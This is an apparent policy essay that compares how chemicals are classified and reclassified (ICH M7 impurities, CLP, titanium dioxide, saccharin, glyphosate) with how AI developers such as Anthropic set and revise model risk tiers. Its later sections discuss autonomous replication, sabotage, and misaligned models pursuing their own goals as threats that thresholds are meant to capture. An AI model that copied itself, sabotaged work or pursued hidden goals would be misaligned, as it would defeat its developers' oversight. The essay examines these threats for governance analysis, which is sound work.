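Fireworks come in so many kinds, and there are so few places to test them, that the UN rules include a table of default classifications. With the national authority's agreement, a manufacturer can use the table instead of the full set of tests. A colour shell at least 180 millimetres across goes in Division 1.1, for goods that may explode all at once. A smaller shell with no more than 25% flash powder in its explosive content usually goes in Division 1.3, for goods that are mainly a fire hazard. The manufacturer can still choose to have a firework classified from test results, and must test any firework not in the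 table.

The table is stricter for large shells than for small ones because size and composition are already some evidence of the danger. The EU's AI law similarly presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power need extra oversight.

### Impurities in medicines

Drug companies have one of the most detailed procedures for handling a possible but untested danger. Making a medicine usually leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and some of these may damage DNA, causing mutations that lead to cancer. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of medicine regulators and drug companies, sets out the procedure in *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7.

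The company first searches for existing data on whether the impurity causes cancer or mutations. If it finds none, it runs two computer predictions based on the impurity's structure, one using rules written by experts and the other using statistics. Both predictions look for structural alerts, parts of a molecule associated with mutations. If neither finds an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test.

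If there is an alert, the company can either keep the impurity below a default limit or test it on bacteria. In the standard test, the bacteria cannot make a nutrient they need, and certain mutations restore that ability. If many more colonies than usual grow, that is a sign that the chemical causes mutations.

| Class | What the company knows | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impurity causes mutations and cancer | Keep it below a limit calculated for that substance |
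| 2 | It causes mutations, but there are no cancer data | Keep it below the default limit |
| 3 | It has a structural alert, but there are no mutation data | Keep it below the default limit, or test it on bacteria |
| 4 | It shares its alert with the drug or a related compound that tested negative | Treat it as non-mutagenic |
| 5 | It has no alert, or adequate data show that the alert was misleading | Treat it as non-mutagenic |

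A negative result from a properly conducted test overrides the alert and moves the impurity from Class 3 to Class 5. A positive result moves it to Class 2. Classes 2 and 3 have the same default limit, so a company that was already meeting it is usually no worse off after a positive result.

The default limit for the impurity is 1.5 micrograms a day in a medicine that people may take for more than ten years. If the daily dose of the drug is 100 milligrams, that is 15 parts per million. ICH associates the limit with a theoretical risk of less than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. ICH calls this figure "highly hypothetical" and expects the true risk to be much lower, because the calculation uses the most sensitive animal species and tumour type.

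The limits are higher for shorter treatments:

| Length of treatment | Limit per day | Dose that would give the same lifetime total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 120 micrograms | 1,270 micrograms |
| More than 1 month, up to 12 months | 20 micrograms | 100 micrograms |
| More than 1 year, up to 10 years | 10 micrograms | 10 micrograms |
| More than 10 years | 1.5 micrograms | 1.5 micrograms |

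The last column is calculated from the total lifetime dose. A person who takes 1.5 micrograms every day for 70 years (25,550 days) takes about 38.3 milligrams in total. If the risk depends on the total, taking about 10 micrograms a day for ten years carries the same risk. For treatments of up to a year, ICH sets the limits well below the calculated dose, which leaves an extra margin of safety.

With enough cancer data, a company can replace the default with a limit for the particular substance. Ethylene oxide causes tumours in half of rats at 21.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. To reduce the risk from one in two to one in 100,000, ICH divides that dose by 50,000, which gives about 0.43 micrograms per kilogram, or 21.3 micrograms a day for a person weighing 50 kilograms. The limit for this known carcinogen is 14 times the limit for an untested impurity with an alert, because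 the default has to cover substances that may be much more potent than ethylene oxide.

The default is still not strict enough for some chemicals, so ICH excludes three groups of very potent carcinogens: N-nitroso compounds, alkyl-azoxy compounds and those resembling aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. Companies have to justify a limit for these case by case, and it will usually be much lower than 1.5 micrograms.

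ICH relaxes the presumption where it would bring little benefit. In early trials that last up to 14 days, companies can ignore an untested alert unless the impurity belongs to one of the three potent groups. For a medicine already on the market, an alert alone usually doesn't require action, but new high-quality data showing that an impurity causes mutations would.

The procedure requires a follow-up test that regulators accept as decisive. A high score on a biology benchmark can raise suspicion about an AI model, much as a structural alert does about an impurity. But developers have no agreed second test that would dispel the suspicion, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how hard it would be to create one.

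### Minimum classifications

Sometimes a regulator has an old classification but lacks the data behind it. The EU faced this problem when CLP replaced a directive that had set different boundaries between categories. The directive called a substance "toxic" by mouth if the dose that killed half of the test animals was between 25 and 200 milligrams per kilogram. Under CLP, a substance in that range belongs in Category 2 if the dose is 50 or less, and in Category 3 if it is between 50 and 300. Without the original number, nobody could tell which category a substance classified as "toxic" under the directive belonged in.

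The EU chose Category 3, the milder of the two, and marked such entries in Annex VI to CLP with an asterisk. According to the text on reachonline.eu, the asterisk means the category is a minimum. A supplier whose data support a more severe category must use that one instead. For example, if a study yields a dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram, the supplier must move the substance to Category 2, even though Annex VI lists it in Category 3.

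This let the EU carry over many entries without repeating animal tests, while suppliers still couldn't rely on the list if they knew a substance was more hazardous than its entry indicated. However, a supplier has to raise the category only if it has the data. A supplier without the data can keep using Category 3 and has little reason to look for evidence that would make its own label more severe.

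### Margins for missing data

Regulators can also respond to missing data by lowering the permitted dose, without changing the classification. They start with the highest dose that caused no harmful effect in a study and divide it by uncertainty factors, often ten for each important gap in knowledge.

A hypothetical pesticide caused no harm to rats at a daily dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in a 90-day study. The regulator divides by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. It divides by ten a third time because there is no lifetime study. The permitted daily dose is 0.03 milligrams per kilogram, or 1.8 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult.

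If the manufacturer then runs a lifetime study and again finds no harm at 30 milligrams per kilogram, the third factor is no longer needed and the permitted dose rises to 18 milligrams a day. But if the study finds harm at every dose above 2 milligrams per kilogram, the permitted dose falls to 1.2 milligrams a day, even without the third factor. The manufacturer therefore has most reason to run the study when it expects a good result.

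These factors can make up for only so much missing data. If four or more gaps each required a full factor of ten, the reference dose would reflect the missing data more than the chemical. An EPA review in 2002 recommended that the agency set no reference dose in that case.

For pesticides in food, US law makes one of these factors the default. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the EPA to add a further tenfold margin to protect infants and children. The EPA can use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that children will still be safe, so the tenfold margin stays when those data are missing. The EPA decides whether the data are good enough, and it has reduced or removed the margin for many pesticides. Environmental groups have accused it of doing so too readily.

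AI developers also leave safety margins, as Google does with its alert thresholds. But their frameworks do not widen the margin by a set amount for each missing test, so outsiders can't see how much difference a gap in the evidence made.

### Do these defaults encourage testing?

Defaults affect what companies choose to find out. Suppose a toxicity test costs €50,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a hazard, and a hazardous classification would cost the supplier €1 million in sales. Testing would then cost the supplier €350,000 on average, which is €50,000 for the test plus 30% of €1 million.

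If the default is no classification, a supplier that doesn't test loses nothing, so skipping the test saves it €350,000 on average. If the default is a hazardous classification, the supplier loses the full €1 million by not testing, so the same test, with the same likely result, saves it €650,000 on average.

A presumption of danger also affects which substances remain untested. If a supplier were 97% sure that its substance was hazardous, testing would cost €1.02 million on average, and it would do better to accept the classification. Because suppliers will test when they expect a good result but mostly won't when they expect a bad one, the substances left under the presumption should be more dangerous than average, which makes the default more accurate over time. If the default were no classification, the suppliers with the most cause for concern would have the strongest incentive not to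 test.

There is good evidence that companies leave large gaps in safety data when neither the law nor the default tier gives them a reason to test. Before REACH, EU law required companies to test new chemicals before selling them in significant quantities, but largely exempted those already on the market in 1981. In 1999, the European Chemicals Bureau found a full set of basic safety data for only 14% of the chemicals sold in the largest quantities, and no data for 21%. In 1998, the EPA looked for publicly available data on such chemicals in the United States, and found a full set of basic toxicity data for 7% and no basic toxicity data for 43%.

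Companies may have skipped tests simply because of the cost, and some may have had results that they did not publish, so these figures don't show that companies were afraid of what they would find. Companies did test new chemicals in the EU, which more directly supports requiring tests by law than presuming that untested chemicals are dangerous.

The evidence that a presumption itself leads to more testing is weaker. *Fachinformationsveranstaltungen für Stakeholder über Neuerungen bei der Einstufung von wassergefährdenden Stoffen*, a brochure from Germany's environment agency (the Umweltbundesamt), describes the water rules as an incentive to replace poorly studied substances, but this is an intended effect rather than a measured one. The actual effect would be hard to measure because operators can use existing CLP hazard classifications to work out their points, and much of the data behind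 those classifications comes from REACH. As Dieter emphasises, the German rules themselves never require a test.

A presumption can also lead companies to take precautions instead of testing. A drug company with a Class 3 impurity may find it cheaper to purify the medicine, which protects patients but leaves the impurity's effects unknown. The same could happen with AI models. Once Anthropic had built its ASL-3 protections, applying them to the next model cost much less than running a large trial that might show they were unnecessary.

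## How is a chemical moved to a different tier?

Under CLP, suppliers who classified a chemical themselves can correct the classification if a new study shows it is too mild or too severe. A harmonised classification, which binds every supplier, changes only through an EU procedure that has usually taken more than five years.

### Classifications that suppliers can change themselves

*Article 15*, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, requires suppliers to take all reasonable steps to learn of new scientific or technical information about their substances. When a supplier finds information that it considers adequate and reliable, it must re-evaluate the substance without undue delay and adopt the resulting classification. It can skip the re-evaluation only if it has a valid scientific reason to think the classification would stay the same. A supplier can remove a warning on the same standard of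 evidence that would require it to add one.

Because each supplier judges whether a study is adequate, two companies can sell the same substance with different warnings. ECHA's public inventory of classifications contains many such conflicts. Some are justified, such as when one company's product contains a different impurity, but others persist because a company hasn't updated an old entry. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) describes late updates to REACH registrations as a continuing problem.

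The EU tried to expose these conflicts when it revised CLP in 2024. Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation *amending Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 on classification, labelling and packaging* (2024), a supplier must give ECHA its reason if it uses a milder classification than the most severe one in the inventory, or if it introduces a more severe one. This makes it harder for a supplier to keep an outdated classification unnoticed, though it doesn't settle which supplier is right.

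### The procedure for harmonised classifications

The chemicals authority of any EU country can propose a harmonised classification or a change to one. A supplier can propose one only for a hazard class in which the substance has no entry yet. According to ECHA, only national authorities can propose revising an existing entry, so a supplier with information that may change one must take a proposal to the authority of a country where the substance is on sale. Even a manufacturer with an excellent study showing that its solvent does not cause cancer must keep the cancer warning on its label until it has persuaded that authority, a committee and the European Commission.

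The 2024 revision made this route slightly more open. A national authority must now tell ECHA why it accepted or refused a supplier's proposal, and ECHA passes the reason on to the other countries. The Commission can also ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal, which helps when national authorities lack the staff to prepare one.

The submitter first announces that it intends to make a proposal, and ECHA publishes the name of the substance within a week. ECHA checks the proposal against the legal requirements and sends it back if it doesn't meet them. The committee has 18 months to give its opinion, but ECHA's *Harmonisation of Classification and Labelling* (2023) explains that this period starts only when the proposal passes the check. Interested parties then have 60 days to comment and the submitter has 42 days to respond, according to ECHA's *Regulatory context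 for harmonised classification and steps to be followed* (2025). One or more committee members draft the opinion, and the committee can choose a different category from the one proposed. Finally, the Commission decides whether to write the classification into law.

*Need for speed* (2022), by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental campaign groups, measured how long these steps took for 361 substances.

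| Step | Legal limit | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| From announcement to final proposal | None | 14 months |
| From final proposal to committee's opinion | 18 months after the proposal passes ECHA's check | 12 months |
| From opinion to Commission's act | None before 2024 | 22 months |
| From act to the date suppliers must comply | Set in each act | 21 months |

The total is 69 months, or five years and nine months. The fastest case took three years and nine months, and the slowest, a copper compound, took almost twelve years. EEB (2024) later put the Commission's share at 37 months, but it seems to have subtracted the committee's 18-month limit from a median of 55 months. Subtracting the committee's actual median of 12 months instead leaves 43 months, about half of which is time for companies to prepare.

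The committee can also finish well before its legal deadline. According to dates listed by APA Engineering, it adopted its 2022 opinion on glyphosate about eight and a half months after the final proposal, and the deadline was in March 2023.

The older text of the law, in reachonline.eu's *Article 37*, required the Commission only to act "without undue delay". Since 2024, the Commission should preferably act before the end of the calendar year following the one in which the committee publishes its opinion. That allows nearly two years for an opinion published in January and about one year for an opinion published in December. Because the median was already 22 months, the new target would speed up many decisions only modestly, and the word "preferably" makes it hard to enforce.

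EEB argues that classification is purely scientific and that the head of ECHA should decide. It points out that ECHA adds chemicals to a separate list of substances of very high concern in a median of six months. That procedure needs no Commission decision if the national representatives agree unanimously. The comparison is a little unfair, since a proposal for that list can often rely on an existing harmonised classification. EEB is more convincing about the wait after the committee has finished its work. The Commission may have good reasons to check an opinion that can lead to bans under other laws, but this should rarely take two years.

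Even after a decision, suppliers get time to change their labels and documents. For example, the EU published new classifications on 20 June 2025 and made them mandatory from 1 February 2027, according to CIRS's *EU Revises Annex VI of CLP Regulation*.

### Deadlines for new labels

The 2024 revision also set deadlines for suppliers to update labels when they change their own classifications. A supplier that finds its substance more hazardous than it thought must update the label within six months of getting the new evaluation's result. For most other changes, including a move to a milder category, it has 18 months.

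The six-month deadline has not yet applied to anyone. According to the Council of the EU's *Chemicals*, in November 2025 the Council approved a delay to 1 January 2028. In June 2026, it agreed with the European Parliament to delay the deadline further, to 1 January 2030, and to allow more time for relabelling when a chemical moves to a higher hazard. Ministers approved the new regulation in November (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). Dobler's *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (2026) puts the new relabelling period at 15 months instead of six, and the savings at €363 million or more.

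Until 2030, suppliers must act without undue delay when a hazard turns out to be more severe, but they have no fixed deadline. After that, a worker could handle a substance for more than a year after its supplier concludes that the label is too mild. Companies would still have less time to add a warning than to remove one, but the difference would shrink from twelve months to three.

### Titanium dioxide

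A harmonised classification can remain in dispute long after the Commission adopts it. France announced in March 2015 that it would propose a classification for titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and the committee gave its opinion in September 2017. In October 2019 the Commission classified the pigment as a suspected carcinogen, but only in powders made up of at least 1% particles no more than 10 micrometres across. Suppliers had to apply the classification from autumn 2021, six and a half years after France's announcement.

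The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. Annulments of EU regulations take effect only once any appeal has failed, so the warning stayed in force until the Court of Justice ruled on 1 August 2025. By then, suppliers had used it for almost four years.

In the Heinrich study, 32 of 100 rats that breathed fine titanium dioxide dust for two years developed lung tumours, compared with 1 of 217 rats that breathed clean air. That difference is too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The dispute was about whether the rats' lungs were overloaded with dust.

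Scavenger cells clear dust from the lungs, but they slow down as they fill up and eventually stop. The committee estimated how full the cells were with the Morrow calculation, which divides the mass of dust by its density to get a volume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cells stop working when dust takes up 60% of their volume. If the dust in a study takes up 40% at the density of solid titanium dioxide, the cells are still working. But if the particles form loose clumps half as dense, the same mass takes up 80%, and the tumours may be due to overloaded lungs. The committee knew about the clumping but used the solid density.

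Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the annulment. According to *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a law firm's commentary for industry, she argued that judges "are not scientists and cannot become scientists" and should check only whether the committee had objectively examined the relevant factors. She accepted that the committee had not clearly explained its choice of density, but she did not think this proved that it had ignored the clumping.

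The Court of Justice upheld the annulment because authorities with wide discretion must be able to show that they actually used it. The court found no explanation in the committee's opinion of how the clumping had affected the choice of density, and held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission.

The judges also had to decide whether a single study could overturn a classification based on the weight of evidence. Ćapeta thought that calling one study decisive contradicted the idea of weighing evidence together. The Court disagreed, because assessors may give some evidence more weight than other evidence. An authority that relies heavily on one study therefore has to defend it in detail.

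The Court held the committee's explanation to a stricter standard than its evidence. If the committee had discussed the clumping at length and then chosen the same density, its classification might well have stood. The legal scholar Bailleux criticizes this approach and thinks the Court's distinctions show it was reluctant to review whether the assessment was manifestly wrong.

The General Court also objected that titanium dioxide had no intrinsic property of causing cancer. CLP classifies a substance for its intrinsic properties, which the General Court took to mean the properties it has "in and of itself". The General Court attributed the tumours instead to the amount of dust and the resulting inflammation. Its reading of "intrinsic" could affect many other substances. Ćapeta preferred a broader meaning that includes hazards due to a substance's form, physical state or use. The Court of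 Justice of the European Union left the question open, since the General Court had added this point only for completeness.

Ćapeta's reading seems better for substances in general. Every poison is harmless at a low enough dose, so a hazard can be intrinsic even if it appears only at a high dose. But if any insoluble dust would cause the same tumours in rats, a warning on titanium dioxide alone would mislead people about the other dusts. The narrow reading would also fit AI models poorly. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on the job a model does and its access to sensitive assets, neither of which the model has "in and of itself".

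### Saccharin

Saccharin moved to a lower tier even though the animal studies against it remained valid. In the 1970s, researchers found bladder tumours in rats fed very large amounts of the sweetener, such as 5% of their diet. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning on products instead. In 1981, the US National Toxicology Program (NTP) added saccharin to its official list of carcinogens as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people. IARC placed it in Group 2B, for possible carcinogens, in 1987.

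Later research explained the tumours. At high doses, sodium saccharin changes a rat's urine so that a solid containing calcium phosphate forms in it. The solid damages the bladder lining, and the surrounding cells divide to repair it. Over a lifetime, this extra division makes tumours more likely, although saccharin does not damage DNA directly. Human urine has a different composition, including much less protein, and the solid doesn't form in the same way.

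Researchers also gave sodium saccharin to 20 monkeys for up to 24 years and found no harm to their bladders. Twenty animals were too few to rule out a small cancer risk. The study was more useful for checking the explanation, because the solid that damaged the rats' bladders did not form in the monkeys' urine.

A large American study compared about 3,000 people who had bladder cancer with about 5,800 who didn't. It found no higher risk among users of artificial sweeteners overall, but it did find a higher risk in some groups of heavy users. Because the study compared many subgroups, a few such results could easily be due to chance, but it couldn't prove that they were.

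IARC moved saccharin to Group 3, "not classifiable", in 1999. It still found sufficient evidence that sodium saccharin causes cancer in rats, but concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to people. CLP has a similar rule for mechanisms that don't operate in people.

The NTP took longer. An industry group asked it to remove saccharin from the list, but in 1997 an advisory panel voted 4 to 3 against doing so. The NTP removed it in 2000, while acknowledging that nobody could prove saccharin completely safe. Congress repealed the warning the same year, 23 years after introducing it.

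Evidence about why the rats developed tumours changed the classification. Another negative study in people would probably have had much less effect, because critics could always have pointed to a group of users too small for it to assess. The explanation gave the agencies a reason to discount the rat studies without claiming to have ruled out every possible risk.

### Glyphosate

The evidence on glyphosate has not led the agencies to agree. The EPA classified the weedkiller as a possible carcinogen in 1985 because a few male mice on high doses had kidney tumours. When a pathologist re-examined the tissue, he also found a tumour in an untreated mouse, which made the difference between the groups less convincing. In 1991, the EPA moved glyphosate to its category for chemicals with evidence that they do not cause cancer, though some of its reviewers disagreed.

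IARC put glyphosate in Group 2A in 2015, but ECHA's committee decided against a cancer classification in 2017 and again in 2022. Both bodies classify hazards, so their disagreement can't be explained by the difference between hazard and risk, as such disagreements often are.

In a 2020 decision, the EPA repeated its view that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. A US appeals court overturned the human-health part of that decision in June 2022, partly because the EPA had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer evidence. The EPA then withdrew the whole decision but said that its scientific findings had not changed. As in the titanium dioxide case, the ruling depended largely on the agency's reasoning. But here the court rejected a finding of low concern, so a duty to explain can work against a lenient classification as well as a strict one.

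None of these bodies can overrule the others, and each classification has its own consequences. California added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens in 2017 because a state law relies on IARC's classifications. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023. Glyphosate's tier therefore depends on which list you check, and this could continue as long as each body finds its own reasons persuasive.

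### Is it harder to move down than up?

The NTP removed ethyl acrylate, a chemical used to make plastics, from its list in the same year as saccharin. Around that time, IARC moved several other chemicals to Group 3 because the tumours they caused in rodents seemed irrelevant to people. One was DEHP, which makes plastics flexible. IARC moved it down in 2000 but returned it to Group 2B in 2011, after concluding that the mechanism behind the tumours might be relevant to people.

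The written rules are a better guide to how regulators treat moves up and down than a count of those moves, which would be hard to interpret. If few substances moved down, the standard of proof for moving them down might be too high, or most of the original classifications might have been right.

| Decision under the 2024 revision | Towards more caution | Towards less caution |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the concentration at which a hazardous ingredient counts | The supplier must lower it if adequate and reliable information shows a hazard below the usual limit | The supplier may raise it only in exceptional circumstances, and the information must also be conclusive |
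| Using a cancer study of a substance with several constituents | A study showing cancer counts | A study showing no cancer cannot override evidence about a constituent |
| Updating the label after a new evaluation | 6 months, before the later changes | 18 months |
| Changing a harmonised classification | National authority, committee, Commission | The same |

The rule on constituents is the strictest of these. Suppose an industrial solvent contains a small amount of a known carcinogen, and a study of the whole solvent finds no tumours. The supplier can't use that study to disregard the evidence about the carcinogen, perhaps because the animals received too little of it for the study to detect an effect. But the rule may lead to unnecessary warnings. Lawmakers exempted unmodified plant extracts for now, because some constituents seem to be hazardous alone but not in the whole extract.

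The procedure for changing a harmonised classification is the same in both directions, but it favours whatever classification is already in place. Manufacturers, who have the strongest interest in a milder classification, need a national authority to propose it for them, and campaign groups that want a stricter one need the same help. Delay leaves people without a warning if a hazardous substance is unclassified, and prolongs an unnecessary warning if the existing classification is too severe. A slow procedure therefore errs on the side of caution only when the existing classification is strict.

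There is a good case for requiring stronger evidence to move a chemical down a tier than to move it up. A study can miss a real hazard because it is too small or too short, and companies have more money to spend on showing that their products are safe than anyone else has to spend on showing harm. A mistaken downward move may also be hard to reverse. IARC took eleven years to return DEHP to Group 2B, and in the meantime manufacturers could cite the lower classification.

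The main argument against the asymmetry is that it can make early warnings permanent. Products with saccharin carried a cancer warning for years after scientists had a good explanation for the rat tumours. A warning that stays after the evidence has changed also makes other warnings less credible. If assessors know a classification will be almost impossible to remove, they may hesitate to impose one on early evidence, which would defeat the purpose of precaution.

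Requiring stronger evidence to move a chemical to a lower tier seems justified, provided that regulators state what evidence would be enough. A long wait once that evidence exists is much harder to justify. A typical proposal spent 22 months with the Commission after the committee's opinion, which added no new animal or human studies. The titanium dioxide proposal waited even longer, and the delay did not correct the flaw that later led the courts to annul the classification.

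## How can an AI model's tier be changed or challenged?

An AI developer can move its own model to a lower tier without the outside approval that changing a harmonised chemical classification requires. The developer can also rewrite the threshold, which no chemical supplier can do. Developers have rarely moved a model down, but Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds several times.

### Moving a model to another tier

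Anthropic left open the possibility of removing the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4, but it doesn't appear to have done so. It plans to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections for models that can help with known weapons (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

The clearest case of a developer lowering a designation is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google DeepMind itself did the further analysis and eventually decided that the model was below the company's critical level for weapons.

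Downward moves are probably rare partly because models don't stay in use for long. Saccharin was on sale for decades, so it was worth spending years finding out why it gave rats tumours. A developer gains little from showing that a model it has already replaced belonged in a lower tier, especially if the replacement is more capable.

A developer can also change its view of the risk while a model's tier stays the same. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI systems from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. The gap made the risk higher than Anthropic had thought but did not change what the models could do.

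### Anthropic's changes to its thresholds

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the board's members. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a log of the changes, by the date it takes effect, but it doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

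| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication became a checkpoint instead of a threshold | At the level first chosen, the ability did not call for ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more fixed lists of protections for future models | The lists were too rigid, and some protections would need the whole industry |
| 3.3, May 2026 | CB-2 now concerns replacing scarce specialists | The new wording fits the threat better |
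| 3.4, July 2026 | The automated research threshold now requires progress to speed up overall | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, a model with this ability needed ASL-3. Since 2024, the ability has been a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster work on safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more about the threat.

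The 2024 revision also removed a safety margin, a sixfold buffer in computing power that Anthropic had aimed to keep between the models it tested and a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be. In the same month, it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that other tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

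Version 3.0 was a much larger rewrite. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave outsiders little reason to follow. No company could provide some protections Anthropic expected to need later alone. For example, RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

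Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and dropped the implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress declined, so that models improved at the same pace as before. That makes sense if the only concern is runaway acceleration. But AI systems could be doing most of the research in this scenario, and human researchers might struggle to check it even at the old pace. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage covers part of that danger.

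Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. Another revision may follow. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic was considering a change to ensure that people stay in control of developing its frontier models.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Anthropic could be criticized for changing thresholds when a model gets close to them, given the dates of some revisions. Until February 2026, one threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that crossing it was getting harder to rule out and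 that the determination depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 and a higher research threshold with a single threshold close to the higher one.

Similarly, Anthropic redefined CB-2 only weeks before its close decision on Mythos 5, and Google DeepMind revised its framework between its assessments of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

This pattern may have an innocent explanation. A company writes a threshold years before any model approaches it, and often discovers that the wording is ambiguous only when it applies the threshold to a real model. Some of Anthropic's changes also added requirements. In March 2025, for example, it created a new threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Before publishing its February warning about AI R&D-4, it had promised to report on sabotage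 risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed that threshold.

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it from the policy documents. A company would rewrite a threshold at about the same time whether it had found a real flaw or wanted to avoid a finding with burdensome consequences. After version 3.0, Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its newer models had crossed AI R&D-4, which had become difficult to determine in February.

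Williams and Freund assessed the rewrite for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the public how seriously the company took those risks. They became more positive after a closer reading, since Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections and would now publish regular reports on its overall level of risk.

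The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the rewrite, Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. But they criticised Anthropic for letting people think the commitment was binding, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

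They also report that Anthropic argued for the change partly on the grounds that the old policy discouraged honest findings. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Chemical suppliers have a similar reason not to run a test that might cost them sales. Milder consequences make it easier for a company to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but the admission then leads to less protection.

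### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's latest finding about a threshold came in November 2026, in documents for its planned stock market listing. The automated research threshold can be met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also be met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

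Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple over some period, which together give a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, models would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same period.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic changed its position on whether the threshold was met. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. On November 2, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that the model did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. On November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

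The last two statements are compatible because one concerns a particular model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But they mean Anthropic declared a threshold crossed without moving any existing model to a higher tier. Allowing this makes sense because measurements of progress lag behind the research, so a company that waited for proof could act too late. However, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, or how much faster it expected progress to become.

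METR had already questioned the August conclusion. From figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, it calculated a factor of 1.97, which in the example above would mean about a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold. METR thought the threshold might have been crossed by July 15, a week after Anthropic's latest revision of the threshold took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The cause of the acceleration was also in doubt. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come mostly from factors other than AI, but thought its models had since become important in sustaining the faster pace.

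Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, went further and concluded from METR's public findings that the threshold had already been crossed (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic made its determination four days later, but the timing doesn't show that METR or Cotra influenced it.

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include central records of all critical AI development and ambitious research on security, but not an automatic pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety work could keep up. This is some evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never pause unless it had committed to doing so. But because the pause was voluntary, Anthropic can also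 decide when to end it.

### What outside reviewers can do

An outsider can contest Anthropic's conclusions if the company grants enough access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect changes that METR's updated review had already taken into account. A critical reviewer can therefore get a company to explain its reasoning better, but the company still decides the tier.

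The terms of access also affect what the public learns. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its account of the evidence they cannot see.

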